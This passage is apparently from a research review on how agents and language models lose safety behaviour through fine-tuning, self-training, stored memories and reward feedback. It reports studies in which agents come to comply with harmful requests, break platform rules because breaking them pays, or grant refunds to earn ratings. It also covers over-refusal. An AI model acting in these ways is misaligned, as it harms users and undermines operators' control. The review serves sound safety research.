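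A second agent had learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from Room 7 onwards. When the researchers made it start from the first room, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, but never returned to its original level. Although the game had not changed, the agent's route through it determined which skills it practised and which it lost.

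Wołczyk and colleagues compared two penalties on the KL divergence from the original policy. The first measures divergence on stored states from the original training, and with it the robot completed all four jobs in 80% of episodes. The second measures divergence on the states the agent currently visits. It failed on both the robot task and *Montezuma's Revenge* but worked best in the dungeon game NetHack, where the original policy already played reasonably well. There it helped raise the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000, but it had difficulty preserving the agent's ability to solve a puzzle deep in the dungeon, because the agent didn't get that far early in fine-tuning. EWC improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all three settings but did worse than the best penalty in each.

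These agents lost skills rather than safety constraints, but an agent can forget a constraint on a rare situation in the same way. If sellers hardly ever ask for the reserve price, that question is a FAR state for the purchasing agent, which may forget to refuse to answer. The robot could at least relearn its lost jobs because they earned reward. The purchasing agent's reward doesn't depend on keeping the price secret, so encountering the question again wouldn't teach it to refuse again.

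The loss would also be hard to notice in ordinary use. Suppose sellers ask for the price in one negotiation out of 1,000, and the agent's refusal rate has fallen from 99% to 50%. If the company reviews 200 random negotiations, it has less than a 10% chance of finding even one leak.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured this kind of hidden loss. They trained agents in small grid worlds until the agents acted safely in every dangerous state (one where at least one action could lead to harm). They then trained the agents on a second layout and tested them again on the first. In a world with good and poisoned apples, the retrained agents chose a safe action in only 93% of dangerous states, with or without EWC. No test run had a violation, however, because the agents' routes avoided the states where they would have chosen an unsafe action.

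In a second world, a frozen lake with holes, the agents still acted safely in 88% of dangerous states after ordinary retraining, but only 10% of runs were safe. With EWC, they acted safely in 94% of dangerous states, and 60% of runs were safe. A small loss of safe behavior can therefore go unnoticed or be disastrous, depending on whether the agent's usual route passes through the affected states. A change in the prices or the sellers could alter that route without any further learning.

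Anisimov and colleagues prevent the loss by calculating a range for each weight within which the agent provably stays safe in every dangerous state, then keeping later updates inside those ranges. Their agents stayed safe in all dangerous states of both worlds. But the calculation needs a complete list of dangerous states and the unsafe actions in each. A program can generate that list for a grid of 16 squares, but not for every way a seller might ask about a price.

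### When the change comes from other learners

In both studies by Coursey and colleagues, the changes were sudden and the learning algorithm was given the timing of each one. EWC needs this timing because it saves the old weights and computes their Fisher values when a task ends. A seller's agent that learns a little from every deal has no definite point at which one task ends. Coursey and colleagues expect subtler changes to require less adaptation but to be harder to detect.

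Experiments with damaged robots also don't test a constraint against another agent that gains from breaking it, because no other agent benefits when the robot speeds. A seller, for example, gains when the buyer reveals its reserve price, so a seller's agent that learns from its profits will tend to repeat whatever messages get past the buyer's constraint.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes the closest experiment. A simulated car had to merge into highway traffic whose density and aggressiveness changed. A learner without constraints averaged 165 violations, and one with fixed constraints averaged 4.76. A third learner, whose constraints adjusted to current and predicted traffic, averaged 1.55, but its reward was 110, compared with 119 under fixed constraints. The experimenter controlled the traffic,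 and the system read the traffic conditions from the simulator instead of inferring them. The system also replaced unsafe actions before the car carried them out, so few violations don't show that the policy itself had stayed safe.

In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) trained several agents together under shared safety constraints and reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50%. They studied how agents can explore safely while learning to cooperate, which is a different problem from retaining a constraint through later changes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists safe adaptation to a changing population of agents as an open problem.

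No published experiment appears to combine several learning agents, changing conditions, and a test of whether old safety limits still hold. Tomashevskiy's merging task could be adapted for this by having the surrounding cars learn too, then returning the merging car to its original traffic with the safety layer switched off.

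## Experiments with language models whose weights are updated again

A language model usually learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, from examples of refusals and ratings of its answers. Later fine-tuning on ordinary business data does not reinforce this behavior, so it is as vulnerable to forgetting as the hammering robot's last two jobs.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested this again and got different results.

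In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models on ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely, as judged by another language model. They also tested the models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, on which guessing scores 25%.

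Some runs changed all the weights. Others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights in place and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. The figures are averages over two random seeds:

| Model and training | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
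| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are far more fragile than general ability. The Llama results are poor support for this. When all weights were trained, 100 examples removed nearly a third of the model's margin over guessing on MMLU, and 5,000 examples removed almost all of it, so the training greatly damaged general ability too. The Qwen results are better evidence, since the model lost less than 5 points on MMLU while the success rate of attacks on it rose from 7% to 64%.

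Strengthening the models' refusals beforehand helped little. The researchers trained copies of both models on another 10,000 refusals, and neither then gave an unsafe answer to any test request. Training on the same 100 harmless examples then raised the attack success rate to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen. Qwen's rate was slightly higher than it had been without the extra refusals.

Fine-tuning may weaken safety training because of a small number of examples whose gradients happen to oppose it. To test this, Guo and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful training data, and trained Llama on the 100 least similar. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. They infer that conflicting gradients affect how much safety is lost but aren't needed for the loss to occur. The test rules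 out a few bad examples as the whole cause, but it doesn't rule out interference, because the examples have to be ranked before training starts, and in the two-weight network described earlier the gradients came into conflict only after the first step.

In *Safety Offset Learning* (October 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data barely weakened models' refusal of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on a cleaned version of Alpaca, and a judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After 300 updates, the average scores on AdvBench, a standard test, were between 1.00 and 1.13. Training on openly harmful answers gave scores between 4.59 and 4.74.

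Both studies used the same 8-billion-weight Llama model, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement. The number of updates can't explain it either, because the 100-example runs by Guo and colleagues that changed all the weights took only 25 updates. The training method is a likelier explanation. At least some of the runs in *Safety Offset Learning* used LoRA, and Guo and colleagues also found no loss with LoRA and 100 examples. The two studies also used different test requests and different scores. As of October 2026, the 2023 finding holds for some training methods but not all. Changing all the weights can remove most of a model's refusals in a few dozen updates. LoRA preserves refusals when there is little training data, but the Llama figures suggest that this protection weakens as the data grow.

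Wang, Hu and colleagues found that refusals weakened substantially when the model was trained on harmless requests it had at first tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. This training raised the AdvBench scores to between 2.08 and 2.82. In four smaller runs with identical answers, the final score rose from 1.07 when the model had initially refused 6% of the training requests to 2.03 when it had refused 88% of them. Each level was run only once, but the score increased with the initial refusal rate across all four.

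This could happen to a company by accident. Suppose the purchasing agent refuses to tell sellers the delivery address because the question sounds like a request for confidential information. The company collects these mistaken refusals and trains the agent to answer. If the agent learns to refuse less in general, it may also become more likely to reveal its reserve price. Screening the data would not help, since an automatic filter flagged none of the examples in the study. Testing the agent on everyday requests would not help either, since the retrained 8-billion-weight Llama refused 3.5% of ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before.

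### Models that train on their own attempts

A person chose the training data in those experiments, but Shao and colleagues tested systems that produce their own. In one of them, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them and learns from the results by reinforcement. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model this way for 200 steps. Every 10 steps, they measured the share of safe responses on HarmBench, a fixed set of harmful requests.

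The safe share drifted downwards over the run, without the sudden collapse that Guo and colleagues saw. Shao and colleagues also compared finished systems with their starting models. Every Absolute-Zero model they tested, with 7 or 14 billion weights, had become less safe. So had AgentGen, a 70-billion-weight Llama model that trains on planning tasks in environments it generates. (They found losses in agents that only accumulate memories, too.)

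The repeated checks make this one of the few experiments to trace drift over time rather than compare two endpoints. However, at least one of the two starting models in the 200-step runs was a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The caution it lost had come from its earlier data, and may be easier to lose than refusals that a developer has deliberately trained.

The most striking case was SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen and trains itself on new tasks built around its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful or biased instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing pages that it had previously avoided. Its rate of unsafe intentions rose in most risk categories on a safety benchmark for such agents.

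Shao and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting of risk awareness. It could also be a true conflict of the kind described earlier. An agent that refuses an instruction never completes it, so if training favours completed tasks, the agent may have learned to be less cautious. Adding practice tasks in which stopping counts as success would help to distinguish the two explanations. A few such tasks might be enough to restore caution if the agent had merely forgotten it, but if completion and caution were in conflict, the outcome would depend on how much training rewarded each.

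### Overwritten or no longer triggered

When a model stops refusing, the old behaviour may be gone, or it may still be there but not triggered. A company would have to train a lost behaviour again in full, but might need only a little retraining to restore one that was still there.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, give evidence that fine-tuning damages the behaviour itself. They studied a model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Earlier work had linked refusal to a small set of directions in the space of these numbers. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10 harmful examples and found that harmful requests produced hidden states that lay less and less along the original refusal directions. They then estimated the refusal directions again from the fine-tuned model and measured how far they had turned:

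Drift = 1 − (1/k) Σ cos αᵢ

Here k is the number of directions, and the αᵢ are the angles between the old and new sets. The result is 0 if the two sets span the same space and 1 if they are perpendicular. A single direction that turned by 60 degrees would give 0.5. This drift grew steadily during training, and the attack success rate rose with it.

These results come from training on harmful data, so they may not hold for ordinary data. They are also hard to read as proof of overwriting, because the refusal directions rotated even in runs where training had erased nothing. Those runs used ReFT, one of the two training methods, which freezes the model's weights and learns edits to its hidden states. Deleting the edits would restore the original model exactly.

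Guo and colleagues argue instead that a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but that a late step that turns detection into refusal fails. Their main evidence is that few examples are needed to restore refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 examples of refusals brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 examples of refusals were enough.

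The researchers also restored some refusals without any training by making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the Llama model that had received 10,000 extra refusals, this cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version that had received only 256, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. When they decoded the hidden state at each layer, they found that the signal for refusing still grew towards the output, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher.

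They also found that copying the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result is less informative than it looks, because a model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so copying it is close to copying the answer.

Easy recovery is consistent with the behaviour having survived, but refusing may also just be easy to learn. A model that had never refused anything might start to do so after ten examples, and might then refuse far too much. General ability mostly held up after the repair, but it was tested with exam questions, which don't measure whether a model turns away harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A model made to begin its answer with an apology will also tend to refuse, whatever the request.

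To test whether the old behaviour survived fine-tuning or was overwritten, researchers could take the fine-tuned model and a similar model that has never learned to refuse, and train both on the same ten refusals, all concerning one kind of harm. They could then test both models on other kinds of harm and on harmless requests with similar wording. If the old behaviour survived, the fine-tuned model should return to its former pattern, refusing harmful requests on subjects absent from the ten examples while still answering the harmless ones. If it was overwritten, the fine-tuned model should do no better than the other. The recovery tests by Guo and colleagues appear to compare each model only with its own earlier versions, so they can't show which of these happened.

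Each view may be right for a different amount of training. Guo and colleagues themselves describe the damage after 5,000 examples, when MMLU scores also fell, as consistent with catastrophic forgetting. On present evidence, survival seems the better explanation after a short run on harmless data, but the question remains open for longer runs.

### Why the kind of update matters

The source of the training answers matters, as does the amount of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it usually learns from answers it has just produced, which researchers call on-policy data.

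*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised training. The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. In each comparison, both methods used the same prompts. The reward in reinforcement learning was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers ran each method with many settings and compared only the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones. Supervised training reached similar scores on the new task but caused a much greater loss of old skills, especially after training on mathematics.

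To find out what predicts the loss, they built a small test that they could run to completion. A simple network learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, and then trained on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so there were many different ways to be right. The researchers measured how well various kinds of change predicted the forgetting of clothing:

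| Measure of change from the starting model π₀ | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher values | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, unweighted sum | 0.34 |

In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. The Fisher-weighted change in the weights explained much less in the small test, although it is essentially what elastic weight consolidation penalises.

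The purchasing agent illustrates why on-policy training changes a policy less. Suppose a seller opens with a high price, and the agent replies with a polite counteroffer 60% of the time, a blunt one 20% of the time and immediate acceptance 20% of the time. The reward is 1 for either counteroffer and 0 for accepting. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded replies more common in proportion to how often the agent already gives them, so 75% of its replies become polite counteroffers and 25% become blunt ones. The divergence from the starting policy, KL(π ‖ π₀), is ln 1.25, or about 0.22. If the company instead trains the agent to imitate a negotiator who is always blunt, the agent earns the same reward, but the divergence is ln 5, or about 1.61.

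*RL's Razor* proves that, for a yes-or-no reward, this kind of learning ends at the rewarded policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies is convex, which is generally not true for neural networks. It also measures closeness by KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), though the table suggests that the order makes little practical difference.

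Further tests suggest that forgetting depends on the answers used in training rather than on the algorithm. In the digit task, the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the starting model's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the science questions, training the model to imitate only its own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training.

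*Retaining by Doing* explains the same advantage differently. If π* is the ideal policy for the new task, supervised training lowers KL(π* ‖ π), which is large when the model π rarely gives answers that the ideal policy gives. The model has to spread its probability to cover those answers, which may make old behaviour less likely. Reinforcement learning lowers KL(π ‖ π*), which is large when the model gives answers that the ideal policy would avoid. This training can shift the part of the model's behaviour that concerns the new task without changing the rest.

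The paper illustrates this with a model made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one that must move to the new task. When both methods had learned the new task equally well, supervised training had reduced the overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12, while reinforcement learning had barely changed it. When the model had only one curve, reinforcement learning reduced the overlap more, by 0.70 compared with 0.64 for supervised training. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

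The differences in real models were large. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on one task at a time and measured the average loss on others:

| New task | Loss after supervised training (points) | Loss after reinforcement learning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the usual KL-divergence penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most cases. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports only a modest effect from this penalty. How recently the model had generated its training answers mattered more. A model forgot severely when it imitated correct answers that it had generated once, before training, but forgot little or nothing when it generated new ones at the start of every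 pass through the data. In robots that follow spoken or written instructions, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds little forgetting under reinforcement learning, and much more after switching to supervised training.

The advantage of on-policy training is well supported, but KL divergence may not fully explain it. In *Retaining by Doing*, a small Qwen model lost 14.0 points after training to imitate its own early answers, with a divergence of 3.0. It lost only 11.9 points after training to imitate another model's answers, even though the divergence was 9.2. A small Llama model trained on arithmetic with reinforcement learning lost no points, despite a divergence of 70.6. A company therefore can't set a single safe limit on divergence for every new task.

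Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that reinforcement learning preserved more earlier skill than supervised training despite a larger KL divergence. This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it sounds, because they tested only one 3-billion-weight model and measured divergence on old tasks, whereas the claim in *RL's Razor* is about divergence on the new task. Their reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model, so they compared supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

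The bell-curve explanation also has a weakness. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) discusses a similar analysis by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, in which the supervised objective fits only new data while the other objective fits a mixture that includes old behaviour. Some of the difference in forgetting therefore comes from the target rather than the direction of the divergence. A supervised learner that also received old examples might forget as little.

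### Skills are not constraints

Most of this evidence concerns skills. *RL's Razor* measured forgetting with six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. None of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Retaining by Doing* included two safety tests but averaged their scores with those of three other tests. A model that lost 10 points on both safety tests and gained 7 on each of the others would show an average loss of −0.2 (a gain of 0.2), the same figure as in the general-knowledge row above. Nothing suggests this happened, but the average can't rule it out.

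*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as fine-tuned models moved further from their starting points in KL divergence, which suggests small updates also help preserve constraints. But Absolute-Zero became less safe even though it learns from its own attempts. Shao and colleagues didn't train a matching model by imitation, so it's unclear whether imitation would have been worse.

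On-policy training may protect an agent's skills better than its constraints, because among the policies that earn the most reward, it favours the one nearest to the agent's existing policy. If the purchasing agent gets its best deals by revealing the reserve price, every policy with the highest reward leaks the price, including the nearest one. In supervised training, the company can remove leaks from the examples before the agent imitates them. In reinforcement learning, the agent produces the examples itself, so the company has to penalise leaks in the reward.

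A low divergence on the new task is also poor evidence about a constraint that the new task never tests.

### From small models to frontier systems

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1 and 14 billion weights, and the largest has 70 billion. Guo and colleagues say it is unknown whether refusals are equally fragile in the largest frontier models, and *RL's Razor* makes the same reservation about its link between divergence and forgetting. Losses may be smaller in those models, since in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* larger models kept higher safety and helpfulness scores at the same divergence. But AgentGen lost safety at 70 billion weights, so size alone doesn't prevent the problem.

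Safety training also differs. Guo and colleagues strengthened their models' refusals with supervised examples and a related method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They did not test refusals taught by reinforcement learning from human ratings, which might be harder or easier to undo. The direction of these results probably applies to frontier systems better than the numbers do. The rise from 6% to 75% after 100 examples was measured in one small model trained in one way, so it is not a reliable estimate for a commercial model.

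A developer has every version of its system's weights, so it could report refusal rates on the same requests before and after an update. It could also report the training method, the amount of data and whether the data included refusals. Unless readers know that the data contained no refusals, they can't tell whether a stable refusal rate means that the model retained its earlier training or that the developer trained it to refuse again.

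## Experiments with language-model agents that learn from memory and from one another

A company that can't change its agent's weights can still let the agent learn from notes on its own work. Such an agent learns in a loop. For the purchasing agent, the loop has four steps:

1. The agent negotiates with a seller. This produces a record of the messages and some feedback, such as the price it paid.
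2. The agent condenses the record into a short note, for example "asking about delivery first softens the price", and adds it to its memory.
3. Before the next negotiation, a search program picks the notes that best match the new task and copies them into the agent's prompt.
4. The agent negotiates with those notes in its context, and the new record supplies the next note.

An agent like this can stop refusing even though its weights never change, because the notes override its earlier training. A language model chooses what to write next based on everything in its prompt. If the prompt contains three accounts of tasks the agent completed, the agent is more likely to complete a fourth and less likely to refuse. The weights that produced the refusals are intact, so the refusals return if the operator deletes the new notes.

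### Notes from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, either on working copies of websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks from separate benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 harmful browser tasks, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 test cases, and SafeAgentBench supplied 269 hazardous household instructions. For each step, a search of the collected notes returned three.

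In the offline version of the experiment, the system prepared all the notes in advance and then froze the memory. The attack success rate rose for every model on every benchmark, by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, 3 to 12 on the household benchmark and 2 to 7 on Agent-SafetyBench.

In the online version, the agent kept adding notes as it worked, about failures as well as successes. Notes also make the prompt longer, and a longer prompt can by itself make a model less reliable. To check for this, the researchers took the notes out and padded the system instructions until the prompt was as long as before. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

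| Model | BrowserART, no notes | With notes | Padded prompt | Household, no notes | With notes | Padded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

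Some of these differences are small. Claude's rise on BrowserART is five tasks out of 100, which could be chance. But the rate rose with notes in all ten comparisons, while the padded prompts stayed within about three points of the starting rate, so the content of the notes matters much more than their length.

The padding was not quite neutral, though, because GPT-4o wrote it by adding details, clarifications and constraints to the instructions while keeping their safety requirements. The extra constraints might make a model more careful and so hide some of the harm caused by length. Irrelevant notes of the same length would have been a cleaner control. Still, the hidden harm would have to be large to account for GPT-4o's 13-point gap.

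In the household, agents that read seven or nine notes at a time were consistently less safe than those that read one or three. This fits the view that the notes' content makes agents less safe, but it is weaker evidence than the table, because nine notes also make the prompt much longer and the padding matched the length of only three.

Most of the rise in attack success rate came within the first few checks, which the researchers made every 10 or 20 tasks, and no model returned to its starting level. Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent, built on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 tasks. Its attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more unsafe cases out of 657. They interpret this as a continuing decline in safety. A three-point change in a single run is weak evidence for that, though it suggests the agent doesn't recover by itself.

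### Why notes favour acting

The notes look harmless. In one example, the agent was told to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. The search returned three notes with advice to focus on the objects the task needs, to find an object before using it, and not to worry about unnecessary steps. This is sensible advice for household chores, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to do the chore at all.

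Zhao and colleagues call this an execution bias. An agent that works on harmless tasks has no occasion to refuse, so its notes describe how to get things done. To see how the bias works, three annotators examined cases in which an agent acted safely without notes and unsafely with them. They gave each case one main cause:

- In sensitive execution, a note describes an action that is harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as lighting a flame.
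- In standard execution, a note gives a general routine, such as opening a container and putting something inside, and the agent applies it where it should have refused.
- In format recovery, a note helps the agent lay out its answer correctly, so it completes a harmful task that it had previously botched.

For GPT-4o on BrowserART, the shares were 45%, 50% and 5%. In the household, format recovery accounted for 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model.

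In format recovery, the agent was already willing to do the harmful task but had failed for a technical reason. Part of the rise in attack success rate in the household therefore comes from agents becoming more competent, and the rate doesn't distinguish this from a greater willingness to act. The other two categories may include some of the same effect, since a general routine can also help an agent finish a task it would have attempted anyway. Counting refusals would better measure whether an agent had become less cautious.

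Zhao and colleagues tested whether notes about refusing make an agent more likely to refuse, as notes about acting may make it more likely to act. They mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlled what the agent's notes recorded about the harmful tasks. When GPT-4o's notes described carrying out these tasks, its attack success rate kept rising. When some or all of the notes described refusals, most of the rise disappeared, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. The researchers attribute this to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

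Both results suggest that the agent tends to repeat the kind of action its notes describe, without reliably distinguishing when that action is appropriate. Suppose the purchasing agent stores the note "declined to share internal figures with the seller". The note might help the agent keep its reserve price secret, but it might also stop the agent from telling a seller how many tonnes of steel the company wants, which would make a deal impossible.

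Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that safety and usefulness fundamentally trade off may be too strong, because they varied what the agent had done in the past but not how precisely the notes described it. A note that named the reserve price and explained why it is secret might protect the constraint with less loss of usefulness.

### A coding agent and a generous service agent

Shao and colleagues found the same kind of loss with other models and memory systems. They had SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past attempts into strategies, work through three rounds of software repairs using a Qwen3 coding model with 480 billion weights. (SE-Agent is unrelated to the computer-using SEAgent described earlier.) They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the strategies in its prompt.

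It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them, while the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with them, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Tracking only successful attacks would therefore miss more than half of the change in the agent's willingness to try.

Shao and colleagues didn't run a control for prompt length here. Zhao and colleagues' results make length an unlikely explanation, although they were obtained on different tasks.

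The agent recovered some of its lost caution when the prompt described the memories as "for reference only" and told it to make its own decision. Refusals rose to 66.9%, regaining only 12.5 of the 45 percentage points lost, and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The instruction added no safety training, so it must have drawn on caution that the model still had.

Agents can also learn bad shortcuts from memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one, calm reassurance had earned the best ratings, and Gemini-2.5-Pro recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the action with the best record over the one that served the user or the company. Without the history,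 none of the models made this choice in any of the test cases.

This is a clean comparison because only the history changed. But the researchers wrote most of these histories to make the shortcut look attractive. The 60% therefore measures how susceptible a model is to misleading experience, and real experience may mislead it less often.

They also let one service agent, built on a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, gather its own experience over 100 simulated conversations, and tested it on ten requests every ten conversations. It stayed safe until the test at conversation 60, when its behaviour suddenly got much worse. They found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

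Each check used only ten requests, so the curve is coarse, and one run isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. But the logs contain a plausible cause for the jump, which contrasts with the gradual decline the same researchers saw when models updated their weights. Weight updates average over thousands of training examples, so any single example has little effect, whereas a note can dominate the prompt whenever the search returns it. If the purchasing agent once revealed its reserve price and happened to get an excellent deal, that note could affect every similar negotiation afterwards.

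### When breaking the rule pays

In these studies, the earlier experience mostly did not focus on the harmful behaviour. Han and colleagues instead studied what happens when an agent sees directly that breaking a rule is beneficial. They call the resulting change the alignment tipping process.

The study used 16 small role-playing situations. In one, the agent plays a taxi driver who can take a faster route and earn $13 a day or a slower one and earn $12, but the platform requires the slower route. The prompt tells the agent to maximise its income. After each choice, the agent learns what it earned and, if it broke the rule, that nobody noticed. The next prompt contains the full history of its choices and rewards.

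The researchers used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in three versions. One had no additional training. The other two had learned to follow the rules, either through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, or through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is a form of reinforcement learning. Each version faced 64 test prompts over six rounds. The table gives the share of choices that broke the rule, and how far each trained version was below the untrained one in the same round:

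| Model | Violations, round 1 | Violations, round 6 | Points below untrained, round 1 | Points below untrained, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 42.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| Qwen, DPO | 29.7% | 43.8% | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 23.4% | 46.9% | 18.8 | 10.9 |
| Llama, untrained | 50.0% | 73.4% | – | – |
| Llama, DPO | 18.8% | 45.3% | 31.2 | 28.1 |
| Llama, GRPO | 7.8% | 20.3% | 42.2 | 53.1 |

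Violations rose in every version. Han and colleagues conclude that the benefits of the training erode rapidly, and they describe Llama's DPO training as nearly undone because the trained model's final violation rate, 45.3%, is close to the untrained model's 50.0% in the first round. But the untrained model's rate had risen to 73.4% by the sixth round, so the training still prevented almost as many violations as it had at the start. For two of the four trained versions, the advantage over the untrained model grew. The history of rewards made all the models less obedient, but the training kept much of its effect.

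One objection is that the experiment rewards the agent for misbehaving. The prompt gives it two conflicting instructions, to follow the platform's rule and to earn as much as possible, and the feedback shows consequences only for the second. The agent may therefore reasonably infer that the operator wants it to break the rule. The study has no version in which following and breaking the rule earn the same amount, which would show how much of the rise in rule-breaking comes from the reward.

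The objection limits what the numbers mean, but the experiment is still relevant, because a company that scores its purchasing agent on savings and never checks for leaks has set up the same conflict. The experiment can't show whether an agent would break a more serious constraint as easily, because Han and colleagues deliberately chose situations without moral weight. A model that takes the faster taxi route for an extra dollar might still refuse to help with a crime.

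### Tools that the agents hardly used

Han and colleagues ran a similar test with mathematics problems. The agent could write and run a program at a cost of 3 units or reason without one at a cost of 1. It first practised on easy problems that don't need a program and then faced hard ones. Over four rounds, the share of hard problems on which it ran a program fell from 8% to 2% for the untrained Qwen model and from 8% to 0% for both trained versions. The GRPO version's accuracy on the hard problems rose from 83% to 92% in the second round and then dropped to 54% in the fourth.

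Tool use is a weak stand-in for a safety constraint, because solving a problem without a program breaks no rule. The figures are also weak because all three versions began at 8%. Training was supposed to teach the models to use the tool, but it had no visible effect that experience could override.

Losing the tool also can't explain most of the drop in accuracy. An agent that used programs on 8% of hard problems and then stopped would directly lose at most 8 points, but the GRPO version lost 29 points between the first round and the last. Han and colleagues suggest that steady exposure to easy problems also made the model's reasoning shallower. If their figures are right, shallower reasoning must explain most of the drop, and it is a loss of skill rather than of a constraint.

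### Agents in groups

A group of agents can be less cautious than any of its members, even before they learn from one another. Shao and colleagues let a program rearrange a coding agent's workflow to improve its score on ordinary programming problems. The best arrangement had the model make three separate attempts and then combined them into one answer. The share of harmful coding requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

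A simple calculation comes close to this figure. If the three attempts are independent and the final step prefers any attempt that complies over one that refuses, the system refuses only when all three attempts do, which has a probability of 0.363³, or 4.8%. Real attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck. But Shao and colleagues did find that the final step favoured more detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail.

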